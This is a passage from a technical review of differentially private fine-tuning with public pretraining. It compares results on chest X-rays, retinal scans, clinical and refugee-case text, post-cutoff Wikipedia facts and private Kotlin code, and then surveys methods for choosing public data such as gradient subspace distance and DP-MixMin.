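The strongest claim that private fine-tuning works on unfamiliar images comes from X-ray experiments by Berrada and colleagues. They pretrained NFNet-F0, a network with 72 million weights, on ImageNet-21K, a collection of ordinary photographs of objects. Then they privately fine-tuned all the weights on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and the larger MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,000 images. The labels record findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

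The measure was AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| AUC | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, no privacy | Best published, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

At ε = 8, privacy lowered AUC by 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. These losses are about as small as those on ImageNet, even though X-rays have little in common with ordinary photographs. The best published models scored a further 3 points higher, using ensembles on CheXpert and a more complicated design on MIMIC-CXR.

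An average can hide poor results for small groups of patients, and privacy noise could make those results worse because it obscures patterns that few records share. Berrada's team compared AUC across groups defined by age, sex and race in MIMIC-CXR, over 20 runs at ε = 8. The gaps between groups were about as large as in the non-private models.

The X-ray study still lacked the from-scratch baseline that Tramèr and colleagues had asked for. In January 2026, Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, published such baselines for CheXpert and for EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of retinas graded by the severity of diabetic damage. The team trained a Wide-ResNet, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They also trained a small network on the fixed wavelet features that Tramèr and Boneh had used,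 which need no public data.

| AUC | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CheXpert** | | | |
| From scratch | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixed wavelet features | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Pretrained, all layers trained | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| **EyePACS** | | | |
| From scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Fixed wavelet features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Pretrained, all layers trained | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

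On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, pretraining on photographs beat the wavelet formula by 0.3 points at ε = 1 and 2.9 points at ε = 8. On retinal images, it led by 5.6 points at ε = 1 and 13.4 points at ε = 8. The retinal dataset is about a sixth the size of CheXpert, and public features help more when private data are scarce, as in the theorem. Without privacy, pretraining added only 0.3 points to the Wide-ResNet on CheXpert, so public data helped more under privacy there, which is the usual pattern.

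On both datasets, the gain from pretraining grew as privacy weakened. But on CIFAR-10 it shrank, because the pretrained model was already nearly perfect at ε = 1. When the public features fit the private images less well, the network has to change more, which requires a clear signal from the private images.

The CheXpert lead is fragile. Mokhtari's team also applied the changes that De's team had developed on CIFAR-10. At ε = 3, these raised the model on wavelet features from 79.2% to 82.2%, about the same as the 82.0% reached by their best model on CLIP features with the same changes. They fine-tuned only the top of the CLIP models, so full fine-tuning might have done better. In this comparison, though, pretraining on billions of public images gave no advantage over wavelet features, which are computed from a formula.

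Yet the X-ray model of Berrada's team got 86.3% at ε = 1, higher than any score the Mokhtari team got at any ε up to 8, and 8 points above that team's best score at ε = 1 without public data. Some of that difference must come from the larger and better network, the much larger public dataset and a better recipe, so pretraining can't account for all of it. A from-scratch run with the same recipe would show how much pretraining contributed. On present evidence, public photographs probably add several points on chest X-rays, a good deal less than they add on ImageNet.

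Mokhtari's team also found support for the critics' claim that progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't predict progress on sensitive tasks. Each change De's team made had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. On retinal scans with wavelet features, normalisation raised AUC from 57.1% to 66.4%, while the four other changes together changed it by 0.3 points. Averaging over altered copies lowered it slightly. The public dataset that worked best also differed between X-rays and retinal scans.

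Zero-shot accuracy was again a poor predictor of how much pretraining would help. CLIP's largest version got an AUC of 50.7% on retinal scans, about what guessing would get, yet pretraining helped most on those scans.

### Could pretraining do harm?

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, published in March 2026, Ruichen Xu and Kexin Chen give theoretical reasons to expect trouble. They study a small network that separates two classes, each marked by its own feature, which is a direction in the input. The network first trains without privacy on public data. The private data are the same except that all the features have turned by an angle θ. After T private steps, the loss is at most

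e^(−cT) · L(θ) + sampling error + noise error

where c is a learning speed and L(θ) is a bound on the loss at the start of fine-tuning. L(θ) rises with the angle. With enough steps the first term would vanish, and a bad start wouldn't matter. But at a fixed privacy budget, the noise error grows roughly with √T, so the trainer has to stop early, before the effect of the bad start has worn off. If L(θ) is higher than the loss of a network with random weights, the bound is worse than for starting fresh.

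The formula for L(θ) indicates when that happens. Rotating the data moves the feature of class 1 towards the direction that the network learned for class 2. A little past 45°, that feature lies closer to class 2's direction than to its own. A strongly pretrained network then assigns high probability to the wrong class for class 1 examples, whereas a network with random weights doesn't assign high probability to any class.

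This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the actual loss rises. The harm also depends on Xu and Chen's choice to keep the output layer fixed, which means the network can correct its mistake only by rotating its features despite the noise. Developers normally replace the output layer when they fine-tune an image classifier, which removes the old association between a direction and a class. In the model that Thaker's team studied, the same rotation would do no damage, because the two features still span the same plane and the private stage only has to refit their weights. The danger matters more for models that keep their final layer, as language models often do.

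Xu and Chen also ran an experiment at ε = 3. They pretrained networks on upright images, rotated the test images, and used part of those for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing:

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

The larger network did best on upright images and worst at 45° and beyond. In the same study, a small network trained privately on upright CIFAR-10 images without pretraining got 58%, which is better than the pretrained small network did at 45°, so pretraining may have hurt accuracy there. The comparison is loose, though, because the fine-tuning data came from a test set of only 10,000 images. Rotation is also an artificial shift. None of the experiments on tumours, satellite images, X-rays or retinas found that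 full private fine-tuning did worse than private training of the same network from scratch.

### Medical images in public collections

Medical images may resemble a model's pretraining data, because biomedical papers contain many of them. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) examined several benchmarks in which a model answers questions about a medical image, and compared their images with PMC-OA-beta. Developers often use this public collection of 1.85 million figures from biomedical papers for pretraining.

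They matched each benchmark image to the most similar figure in the collection, and flagged the image if the match was closer than 99% of the collection's own figures are to their nearest neighbours. They flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE-En benchmark, or 4.2% with a stricter image network. The stricter network flagged 0.9% of the images in another benchmark, VQA-RAD, and neither network flagged any of 2,000 paintings.

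In a manual check of 20 flagged images, nearly all the matches showed the same view of the body in a different patient, and at most one might have been a copy. This is distribution overlap rather than contamination, and its effect on the models' answers was too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between models.

On one benchmark, OmniMedVQA, contamination was a bigger problem for the questions than for the images. A model trained on a dataset may predict its examples better in their published order than in a shuffled one. All five medical and general models showed this pattern on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, while BLIP-2, an older model without medical training, didn't. Two other popular contamination tests gave false positives, since they also flagged BLIP-2.

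The audit didn't cover CheXpert, EyePACS or PCam, and Berrada's team pretrained its X-ray network on ImageNet-21K, not on medical figures. Overlap is more of a concern for models like CLIP, which are trained on images from across the web. Mokhtari's team found that the CLIP model that scored 50.7% on retinal scans without any training on them scored 59.1% on chest X-rays. Its web training data may well include some X-rays.

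## Evidence from private text absent from the pretraining data

It is hard to guarantee that a text is absent from a large language model's pretraining data, because that data is so large. To test private fine-tuning on unseen text, one team used a model whose pretraining data anyone can search. Another used encyclopedia articles written after the model's training cutoff, and a third used a company's unpublished code. Private fine-tuning captured most of the available improvement on the code, but under a very weak privacy guarantee. On the articles, the model learned few new facts through private fine-tuning.

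### Adding leaked sentences on purpose

*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested one use of private fine-tuning, in which a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its records with differential privacy, then uses the model to write artificial records. The hospital can share these freely because the privacy guarantee also covers whatever the model writes. The team measured how useful the artificial records are by training classifiers on them and testing the classifiers on real records.

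One of their nine datasets, HoC, consists of sentences from cancer research papers, each labelled with the features of cancer it describes. They paired it with OLMo-2 1B, a small language model whose developers published all of its pretraining data. When the team searched those data, they found 58% of HoC's training sentences. They then varied the amount of contamination deliberately:

1. They sorted the sentences into a leaked pool of 5,360 that were in the pretraining data and a clean pool of 4,299 that they couldn't find there.
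2. They built "private" training sets of 4,000 sentences, with the leaked share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of one point.
3. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 on each set with DP-SGD at ε = 4, and used each model to write 4,000 artificial sentences.
4. They trained two kinds of classifier on the artificial sentences and scored them on real ones.

They ran all this three times, producing 303 fine-tuned models. On their scale, 0% is random guessing and 100% is the score of the same classifier trained on 4,000 real sentences. Going from no leaked sentences to all leaked sentences raised the score by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the classifier and on whether they took the average or the best of three runs. For example, one classifier's average rose from 41.9% to 43.2%. In micro-F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall into a score out of 100, its average rose from about 32.3 to 33.2,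 compared with 71.9 when it was trained on real sentences.

The 3.4 figure is the least reliable of these. It comes from a classifier that predicted no label for any sentence in 162 of its 909 runs, and the team excluded those runs. The rise was still statistically significant when they counted the failed runs as zeros.

Contamination therefore helped only a little, much as OpenAI had found for CLIP on images. But the experiment didn't vary distribution overlap. The clean sentences come from the same kind of paper as the leaked ones, and most of the leaked sentences appear in a large collection of research papers within OLMo-2's data, so even with no leaked sentences, the model had seen a great deal of similar writing.

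### Hospital notes and refugee cases

Contamination also doesn't explain why private fine-tuning works on some datasets and not on others. In an earlier analysis with Llama models, Sun and colleagues found that artificial text resembled the real text more closely when estimated leakage was higher (a rank correlation of 0.76), though they warn that the datasets also differ in size, number of labels and difficulty. When they repeated the work with OLMo-2, classifier accuracy didn't rise with leakage. At ε = 2, classifiers for the two most contaminated datasets, financial news and EU legislation, barely beat always guessing the most common label, while the HoC classifier kept the largest share of its accuracy.

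The scores for four other datasets show how uneven the results are. They are micro-F1 scores averaged over three classifiers, with Llama 3.2 1B writing the artificial text:

| Dataset | Records | Real data | Artificial, no privacy | Artificial, ε = 4 | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (hospital discharge summaries) | 4,971 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 62.7 | 52.5 |
| N2C2'08 (hospital discharge summaries) | 620 | 82.6 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 |
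| PsyTAR (patients' posts about side effects) | 5,102 | 80.1 | 68.5 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| AsyLex (refugee cases) | 7,999 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 32.5 | 51.4 |

Private fine-tuning was clearly useful only on MIMIC. N2C2'08 contains the same kind of document but only an eighth as many, which may be why it did so much worse. The team detected no leakage in N2C2'08 or AsyLex. PsyTAR did no better than the commonest label even though about 9.5% of it appears in a public text collection that resembles Llama's pretraining data. (Researchers must sign an agreement to use PsyTAR, so restricted access doesn't prove that a dataset is absent from the web.)

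These scores come from a demanding test of private fine-tuning, because the model has to learn to write whole documents that match their labels, which is harder than learning to label documents. A hospital that only wanted a classifier could fine-tune one privately on the real notes and would probably get better results.

Some findings from the standard benchmarks didn't hold here. Larger models had generally been more accurate under privacy, and on PsyTAR the 8-billion-weight Llama beat the two smaller ones at every ε. But on AsyLex, in the comparison of model sizes, the 1-billion-weight model won at every ε, by 46.8 to 29.6 at ε = 4. The best choice of weights to train also seemed to depend on leakage. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on the two datasets with no detected leakage but mostly did worse on the two with detected leakage, perhaps because full fine-tuning can revive text that the model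 has already memorised. Sun and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on four datasets with wide error bars.

### Facts published after the model's data ended

A model can classify well by learning patterns that thousands of records share, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (August 2026) tests whether a model can learn facts that only a few records contain. The paper uses GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, because its pretraining data are open and contain nothing written after 2020. The researchers collected 231 science articles added to Wikipedia after GPT-J's data ended, and 124 articles on artificial intelligence, mostly about products and models that couldn't have been in its pretraining data. They included related AI articles, such as three on the Chinese company DeepSeek and its chatbot, so that the same facts would appear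 in several records.

The separation isn't perfect. The AI list also includes GPT-2, the language model BERT and the company Alibaba, all of which existed before 2020. The team expected GPT-J to know some of the science concepts from other sources.

To make the dataset large enough for DP-SGD, they mixed in 20,000 older Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned GPT-J with LoRA to write an article from its title, without privacy and at ε = 16 and 8. They describe the privacy unit both as a sequence of 512 tokens and as a whole article. The second would protect more text, so the exact strength of the guarantee is unclear.

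They scored the results with FactScore. A second language model splits each generated article into short claims, such as "DeepSeek is a Chinese company". It then checks each claim against passages from the real Wikipedia article. The score is

FactScore = supported claims / all claims

These are the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are for an average that weights all topics equally, which differs from the one shown by at most 0.2 points.

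| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% (28.4–37.5) | 52.1% (48.9–55.0) |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only, no privacy | 30.3% (26.3–34.4) | 52.6% (49.0–56.1) |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% (27.3–35.7) | 53.5% (50.1–57.1) |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% (29.2–38.2) | 53.6% (50.1–57.1) |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no privacy | 37.7% (33.2–42.0) | 56.1% (52.6–59.5) |

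Without privacy, fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points. At ε = 16, private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points, about 19% of that gain. On science articles, the gain was 4.0 points without privacy and 1.5 points at ε = 16, or about 38%. At ε = 8, private fine-tuning kept 35% of the gain on science articles, but on AI articles the model scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning. The team suggests that private fine-tuning kept more of the gain on science articles because their concepts were more likely to be in the pretraining data.

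These percentages are rough because each is a ratio of two small differences, and the confidence intervals all overlap. They also depend on the baseline. The second row of the table shows a model that was trained to write Wikipedia articles but never saw the new ones. Relative to that model, private training at ε = 16 kept 47% of the gain on AI articles and 29% on science articles, which reverses the order of the two subjects.

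There is better evidence that the private models did worse than the non-private one. All the models wrote about the same topics, so the team could compare them topic by topic, which is more sensitive than comparing intervals. The differences were statistically significant except for ε = 16 on AI articles (p = 0.079). The team didn't run this test between the private models and the original GPT-J, so it isn't established that private fine-tuning taught the model any of the new facts.

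The result also depends somewhat on which model is the judge. When the team used a DeepSeek model as the judge on science articles, the non-private model led the ε = 16 model by 1.1 points and the ε = 8 model by 1.7 at the low-randomness setting used for the main results. When they made the generated text slightly more random, the leads grew to 4.3 and 2.9 points. At the two most random settings, the gaps were half a point or less, and the ε = 8 model was slightly ahead.

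### Fluent text with wrong facts

Most research on private text generation reports perplexity, which would not have revealed this problem. The private models often produced text with lower perplexity than the non-private model did, which is normally better, but their claims were less accurate.

One reason is that perplexity averages over every word, and few words carry the facts. If the probability a model gives the right name falls from 50% to 1% in a 50-word passage, and its other predictions stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of 50^(1/50), or about 8%, even though the model would now almost never produce the name. Measuring perplexity on the model's own output, as the team did, is even less informative, because predictable sentences can be false.

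One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to design algorithms. The non-private GPT-J correctly described it as a model but got its use wrong. The private versions described it as a first-person shooter at ε = 16 and as a video game with an invented developer at ε = 8. Private models also repeated the same false claims across several attempts. On science articles, the non-private model made 1.26 recurring true claims for every recurring false one, compared with 0.88 at ε = 8.

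Five computer science graduate students then checked claims from 30 AI topics. In half of the topics both models had a FactScore of at least 50%, and in the other half both scored below that. The students judged whether each claim was true and whether the Wikipedia article supported it:

| Average rating by the students | No privacy | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring topics: true | 0.51 | 0.43 |
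| High-scoring topics: supported | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Low-scoring topics: true | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Low-scoring topics: supported | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The students found a large gap in how well the two models' claims were supported, even though the team had picked topics where both models' FactScores fell in the same half of the scale. The automatic score may therefore understate how much privacy reduced accuracy. The students agreed with the automatic judge only moderately on the non-private model's claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less on the private model's (0.23 and 0.34). With only 30 topics, the size of the gap is uncertain.

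Private fine-tuning didn't noticeably hurt GPT-J's performance on its pretraining data. On 250 Wikipedia articles from that data, the original model scored 29.7% and all the fine-tuned versions scored between 29.5% and 30.6%. The private models' predictions were less certain on both old and new topics, but on old topics their most likely words overlapped more with the non-private model's. On new topics, the probability they spread to other words may more often have gone to wrong ones.

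### How often a fact must appear

Some of this loss is an intended effect of differential privacy, which should make it hard for a model to learn a fact that only one record contains. A private model could still learn facts that are common in the training data.

To find out how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it, the team invented facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country, and repeated them in the training data. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε of about 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. When the noise was very low, a GPT-2 with random starting weights needed more repetitions than the pretrained one, so public pretraining made the new facts easier to learn even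 though the pretraining data couldn't have contained them.

The thresholds probably don't apply to larger datasets. The dataset had only 30 facts, or about 580 records per pass, and the batches had 64 records. With so little data, the noise is large relative to the gradient. A company with millions of records could use much bigger batches, and a fact that appears in 60 records might then be learnable at the same ε, though nobody has shown this.

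The same team also tested VaultGemma, the Google model that used differential privacy throughout pretraining, at ε = 2. The test articles were probably all in its training data:

| FactScore | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

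VaultGemma trailed the ordinary Gemma models on all three sets. On science articles it was level with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose training data couldn't have included them. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy. The closest is with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many weights. Still, the gaps of 9 to 11 points between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 on the new articles suggest that protecting the pretraining data, as Tramèr and colleagues want, makes a model noticeably worse at facts. A privately fine-tuned model avoids that loss for facts in its public data because it learned them without noise.

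### Code completion in a programming editor

Wikipedia articles are a stand-in for private text, but Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used actual private code in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*. They work at JetBrains, which makes code editors, and they fine-tuned a code-completion model on the company's internal repositories in Kotlin, a programming language JetBrains created. They used no customers' code and have not deployed the model.

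The researchers started from Mellum, a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on more than 4 trillion tokens of public code. It fills in missing code from the lines before and after the gap. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, both without privacy on 8 million examples and with DP-SGD on 80,000 examples. The private run stopped at 80,000 because it had used up its privacy budget of ε ≈ 30.

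The researchers scored the completions on a separate set of Kotlin code. ChrF++ measures how many short sequences of characters and words match the programmer's real code, and the longest-match score rewards consecutive matching lines. A language model also graded each completion from 0 to 1.

| | ChrF++ | Language model's grade | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining only | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
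| Private fine-tuning, ε ≈ 30 | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Non-private fine-tuning | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Share of the gain kept | 92% | 70% | 73% |

Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between the private and non-private models statistically insignificant. That is plausible for ChrF++, where the error ranges overlap, but on the other two measures, the gaps of 0.023 and 0.030 are several times the stated errors of at most 0.005.

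Public pretraining accounts for most of the final score, since the model already got 69.3 on ChrF++ before it saw any internal code. The team didn't train a private model from scratch, but one with 4 billion weights and only 80,000 examples would almost certainly have scored far worse. The internal code was probably also similar in style to code the model had already trained on, since Mellum's developers had specialised it in Kotlin and JetBrains publishes a lot of its own code. In that respect it is like the company chat messages that Tramèr and colleagues gave as an example of private data that look like public data.

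Private fine-tuning kept far more of the gain here than on the new Wikipedia facts. A company's habits in naming and structuring code recur across thousands of files, so noise obscures them less than a fact found in a few articles. The much weaker guarantee must also have helped. At ε = 30, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about ten trillion, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection.

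The team argues that protection is strong in practice because an attack that tries to tell whether a given piece of code was in the training data did much worse on the private model. It scored 0.901 against the non-private model and 0.606 against the private one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 0.606 is still better than guessing, and a stronger attack might score higher.

The non-private model was also fine-tuned on a hundred times as many examples as the private one. Without a non-private run on the private model's 80,000 examples, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from noise and how much from having less data. The team included ε = 4 in its search for good settings but reports scores only for ε ≈ 30, so the accuracy under a meaningful privacy guarantee is unknown.

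## Choosing public data to suit the private task

Mellum was probably pretrained on code similar to JetBrains's own. But the team used only one pretrained model, so the experiment can't show how much the similarity helped. Measuring that requires keeping the private task fixed while varying the public data. Researchers who have done this mostly wanted a rule for choosing public data in advance.

### Measuring the distance between two datasets

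Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, start from the observation that gradients occupy few directions. If public and private images push a network's weights in the same few directions, the public images should be useful. They measure this in four steps:

1. Take one network, a batch of private images and a batch of public images, and give every image a random label.
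2. Compute the gradient of each image separately. This gives one table per dataset, with a row for each image and a column for each weight.
3. Find the k directions that account for most of each table.
4. Compute the angles θ₁ to θ_k between the two sets of directions, and combine them into the distance d = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k).

The distance is zero when both sets of directions span the same space. Random labels make it possible to compare datasets with different classes.

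They tried two ways of using the public data. In preconditioning, the public data only supply directions. The trainer splits each private gradient into the part along the main public directions and the remainder, then clips and adds noise to each part separately. In second-phase pretraining, the developer downloads a pretrained model, trains a small share of its weights on a further public dataset, and then trains those weights privately. These are the AUCs when the private data were chest X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 collection:

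| Public data | Distance (preconditioning) | AUC, preconditioning | AUC, second-phase pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other images from ChestX-ray14 | 0.15 | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| A different chest X-ray collection | 0.36 | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| None | – | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 48.8% | 70.8% |

With preconditioning, CIFAR-100 reduced the model to guessing. Theory suggests why a bad match is so harmful there. For convex problems, Gu and colleagues prove that the extra error is at most proportional to

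√(k·ln(1/δ)) / (nε) + D · √(p·ln(1/δ)) / (nε)

for n private records and p weights, where D grows with the distance. The first term depends only on the k chosen directions. The second covers whatever those directions miss, and with millions of weights even a small mismatch can make it large.

A poor choice of public data did much less harm in second-phase pretraining. CIFAR-100 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, and the best match raised it by 2.1. The pattern was similar on a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Using 300 images from that collection as public data raised the AUC by 1.7 points, using a different skin-lesion collection raised it by 0.1, and using chest X-rays lowered it by 0.5. These effects are small, but the model had already gone through one round of ordinary pretraining.

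Within each experiment, a smaller distance always went with a better private model. Gu and colleagues also suggest measuring the distance on a tiny network of about 30,000 weights to save computation, but this is less reliable when datasets have similar distances. For the skin lesions, the tiny network put CIFAR-100 closer than chest X-rays. A Vision Transformer put the chest X-rays closer, and they did work better on the Vision Transformer.

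The distance also depends on the private images, and the experiments computed it without privacy protection, so the stated ε does not include the privacy loss from computing it. Gu and colleagues designed a private version, but the accuracy guarantee they prove for it requires more private images as the number of weights grows.

Another problem is that, with random labels, the gradients contain information only about the images. Two public datasets with the same images but different labels therefore cannot be told apart, even if one set of labels is far more useful for the private task. Medical collections often have this form, with one set of scans and a separate label for each disease.

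### Ranking public text by its likeness to private emails

Developers can also select public data one passage at a time. Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023) did this for small language models in *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*. An email program that suggests the next word needs a model that answers almost instantly, which rules out the large models that had done best in private fine-tuning.

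In one study, the private data were Enron emails, cut into about 70,000 sequences of up to 256 tokens, and the public data were OpenWebText, about 4 billion tokens of web pages. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with differential privacy to tell the two apart, using five random web passages for every private one. They scored every passage in OpenWebText with this classifier and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then pretrained a new small model on that selection without privacy and fine-tuned it privately on the emails. Because the selection depends on the emails, it uses some of the privacy budget. The classifier had ε = 0.7, and the whole procedure had ε = 7.3.

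The classifier was very accurate, but the selected text was still web text. Of the 100 most common nouns in the emails, 28 were also in the top 100 for OpenWebText, and 39 were in the top 100 for a selected tenth of it.

Even so, a model with 82 million weights pretrained on selected text matched one with 124 million pretrained in the usual way. On GLUE tasks at ε = 4, compared with pretraining on the whole public corpus, selection improved models with 5 and 44 million weights by 4.6 and 3.7 points on film reviews and by 1.4 and 1.8 points on MNLI. Yu and colleagues suspect that MNLI gained less because its text is already closer to the Wikipedia articles in the public data. Like pretraining in general, selection helped less when they fine-tuned without privacy. They report that the method has since produced a text-prediction model for industrial use.

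Selecting public text that resembles the private data helps small models because their capacity is limited. A model with 21 million weights learned as much from a random 15% of OpenWebText as from all of it, so the only way to improve its pretraining was to choose better text. A larger model can learn from the whole corpus, including the parts that resemble emails. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) report that at 355 million weights, the size of GPT-2 Medium, pretraining on the selected 15% and on the full corpus gave the same perplexity, so selection at that size only saves computation.

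### Learning a mixture of public sources

Chen and colleagues use a method called DP-MixMin to choose how much weight to give each of several public sources. The ε it needs grows only with √k, where k is the number of sources. Another approach is to pretrain a model on each of many mixtures and keep the best, but the chance that a random mixture is close to the best one shrinks exponentially as k grows. They prove that doing this search privately can need an ε that grows in proportion to k.

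DP-MixMin avoids pretraining a model for every candidate. Suppose that all the sources contain the same kind of input, and that fᵢ is a perfect predictor for source i. Then a perfect predictor for a mixture with weights λ₁ to λ_k is just the weighted average λ₁f₁(x) + … + λ_k f_k(x). Finding the best mixture therefore means finding the weights that make this average predict the private labels best, which is a convex problem with only k unknowns. The full procedure is:

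1. Split the private data into two parts, for example 10% and 90%.
2. Train a stand-in for each fᵢ on public source i, without privacy.
3. Start with equal weights, and use DP-SGD on the smaller private part to learn better ones.
4. Pretrain a new model on the public sources in the learned proportions, without privacy.
5. Fine-tune that model with differential privacy on the larger private part.

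Steps 3 and 5 both use private data, but their privacy losses don't sum because no X-ray is used in both. If each step runs at ε = 1, the whole procedure also satisfies ε = 1. An X-ray in the smaller part can affect the final model only through the k mixture weights, which satisfy ε = 1. An X-ray in the larger part can affect only the fine-tuning, which also satisfies ε = 1. The drawback is that fine-tuning has 10% fewer X-rays to learn from.

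The argument holds only if each privacy unit falls entirely in one part. The X-ray experiments protect single images, so a patient with scans in both parts loses some privacy in each step. The email experiments protect all of one person's emails together and split the data by person.

A developer could instead use all the data in both steps and divide the privacy budget, for example ε = 0.1 for the mixture and 0.9 for fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues tried this on one disease, the AUC was about the same, because the mixture step had ten times as much data to make up for having a tenth of the budget.

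The noise in step 3 does little harm because there are few weights to learn. With CheXpert as the public source and ε = 1, the private weights had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with those learned without privacy (1 means the same proportions). The weights still need protection. In a test with a deliberately extreme record, an attack could show an ε as high as 5.6 when the weights were learned without noise, but no higher than 0.13 when they were learned with it.

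### Chest X-rays

Chen and colleagues used each of the 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14 as a separate private task. For public data, they used CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, each of which also has 14 labels for findings. They treated each label as a separate source, so every mixture used the same images and the weights determined how much each finding counted in pretraining. Gradient subspace distance can't handle this case, and it gave them no meaningful results.

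They compared four ways of starting a small network, ResNet-18, before private fine-tuning. The scores are macro AUC, the plain average over the 14 diseases:

| Starting point | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 5 | MIMIC-CXR, ε = 1 | MIMIC-CXR, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no pretraining | 63.6% | 67.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| Equal mixture | 67.0% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| Best of several random mixtures | 66.7% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
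| DP-MixMin | 70.7% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% |

The total gain over the first row has two parts. With CheXpert at ε = 1, pretraining on the equal mixture added 3.4 points, and matching the mixture to the disease added another 3.7. With MIMIC-CXR, the two gains were 4.3 and 3.3 points. About half of the improvement therefore came from pretraining on chest X-rays at all, and the rest from choosing the right labels. Choosing the right labels also helped more than using a much looser privacy guarantee, since DP-MixMin at ε = 1 beat the equal mixture at ε = 5 with either public source.

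Neither half is strong evidence about public data in general. The equal mixture already consisted of chest X-rays, so a developer wouldn't get the same gain from arbitrary images. Chen and colleagues didn't include ordinary photographs, which Berrada's team had used to come close to non-private accuracy on other chest X-rays.

The equal mixture is also a weak baseline. The network had a single output and learned to predict the weighted average of the 14 labels. With equal weights, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung add the same amount to that average, so the network wasn't trained to tell them apart. A developer would more naturally give the network 14 outputs, one for each finding, and replace them all before fine-tuning. That network might have provided much of the learned mixture's benefit, but the experiments didn't include it.

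The gain also varied by disease. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the AUC at ε = 1 was 66.9% without pretraining, 71.0% with the equal mixture and 87.2% with DP-MixMin. It accounts for almost a third of the average gain over the equal mixture, and CheXpert has a label for it. The seven of the 14 diseases with an exact counterpart in CheXpert gained 4.0 points on average. The other seven gained 3.4, so the method doesn't depend entirely on the public data having the same label.

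### Emails and mathematical text

For text, the public sources were 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed writing. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Small on each part as its stand-in, then pretrained GPT-2 Medium from random weights on 7.1 billion tokens in the chosen proportions. The private data were about 80,000 emails sent by 148 Enron employees, and the privacy unit was everything one employee had sent. These are the perplexities on held-out emails, where lower is better:

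| Pretraining mixture | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Best of several random mixtures | 20.5 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| DP-MixMin, 30% of the private training data used for the mixture | 16.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |

Perplexity was 16% lower than with the equal mixture at ε = 1 and 14% lower at ε = 5. Setting aside more employees to learn the mixture improved the result, even though it left fewer for fine-tuning. When the mixture was learned from 10% of the private training data, from 12 employees, perplexity at ε = 1 was 18.0 and varied a lot between runs. Twelve people are a small sample for learning 16 weights under a guarantee that protects each person's data.

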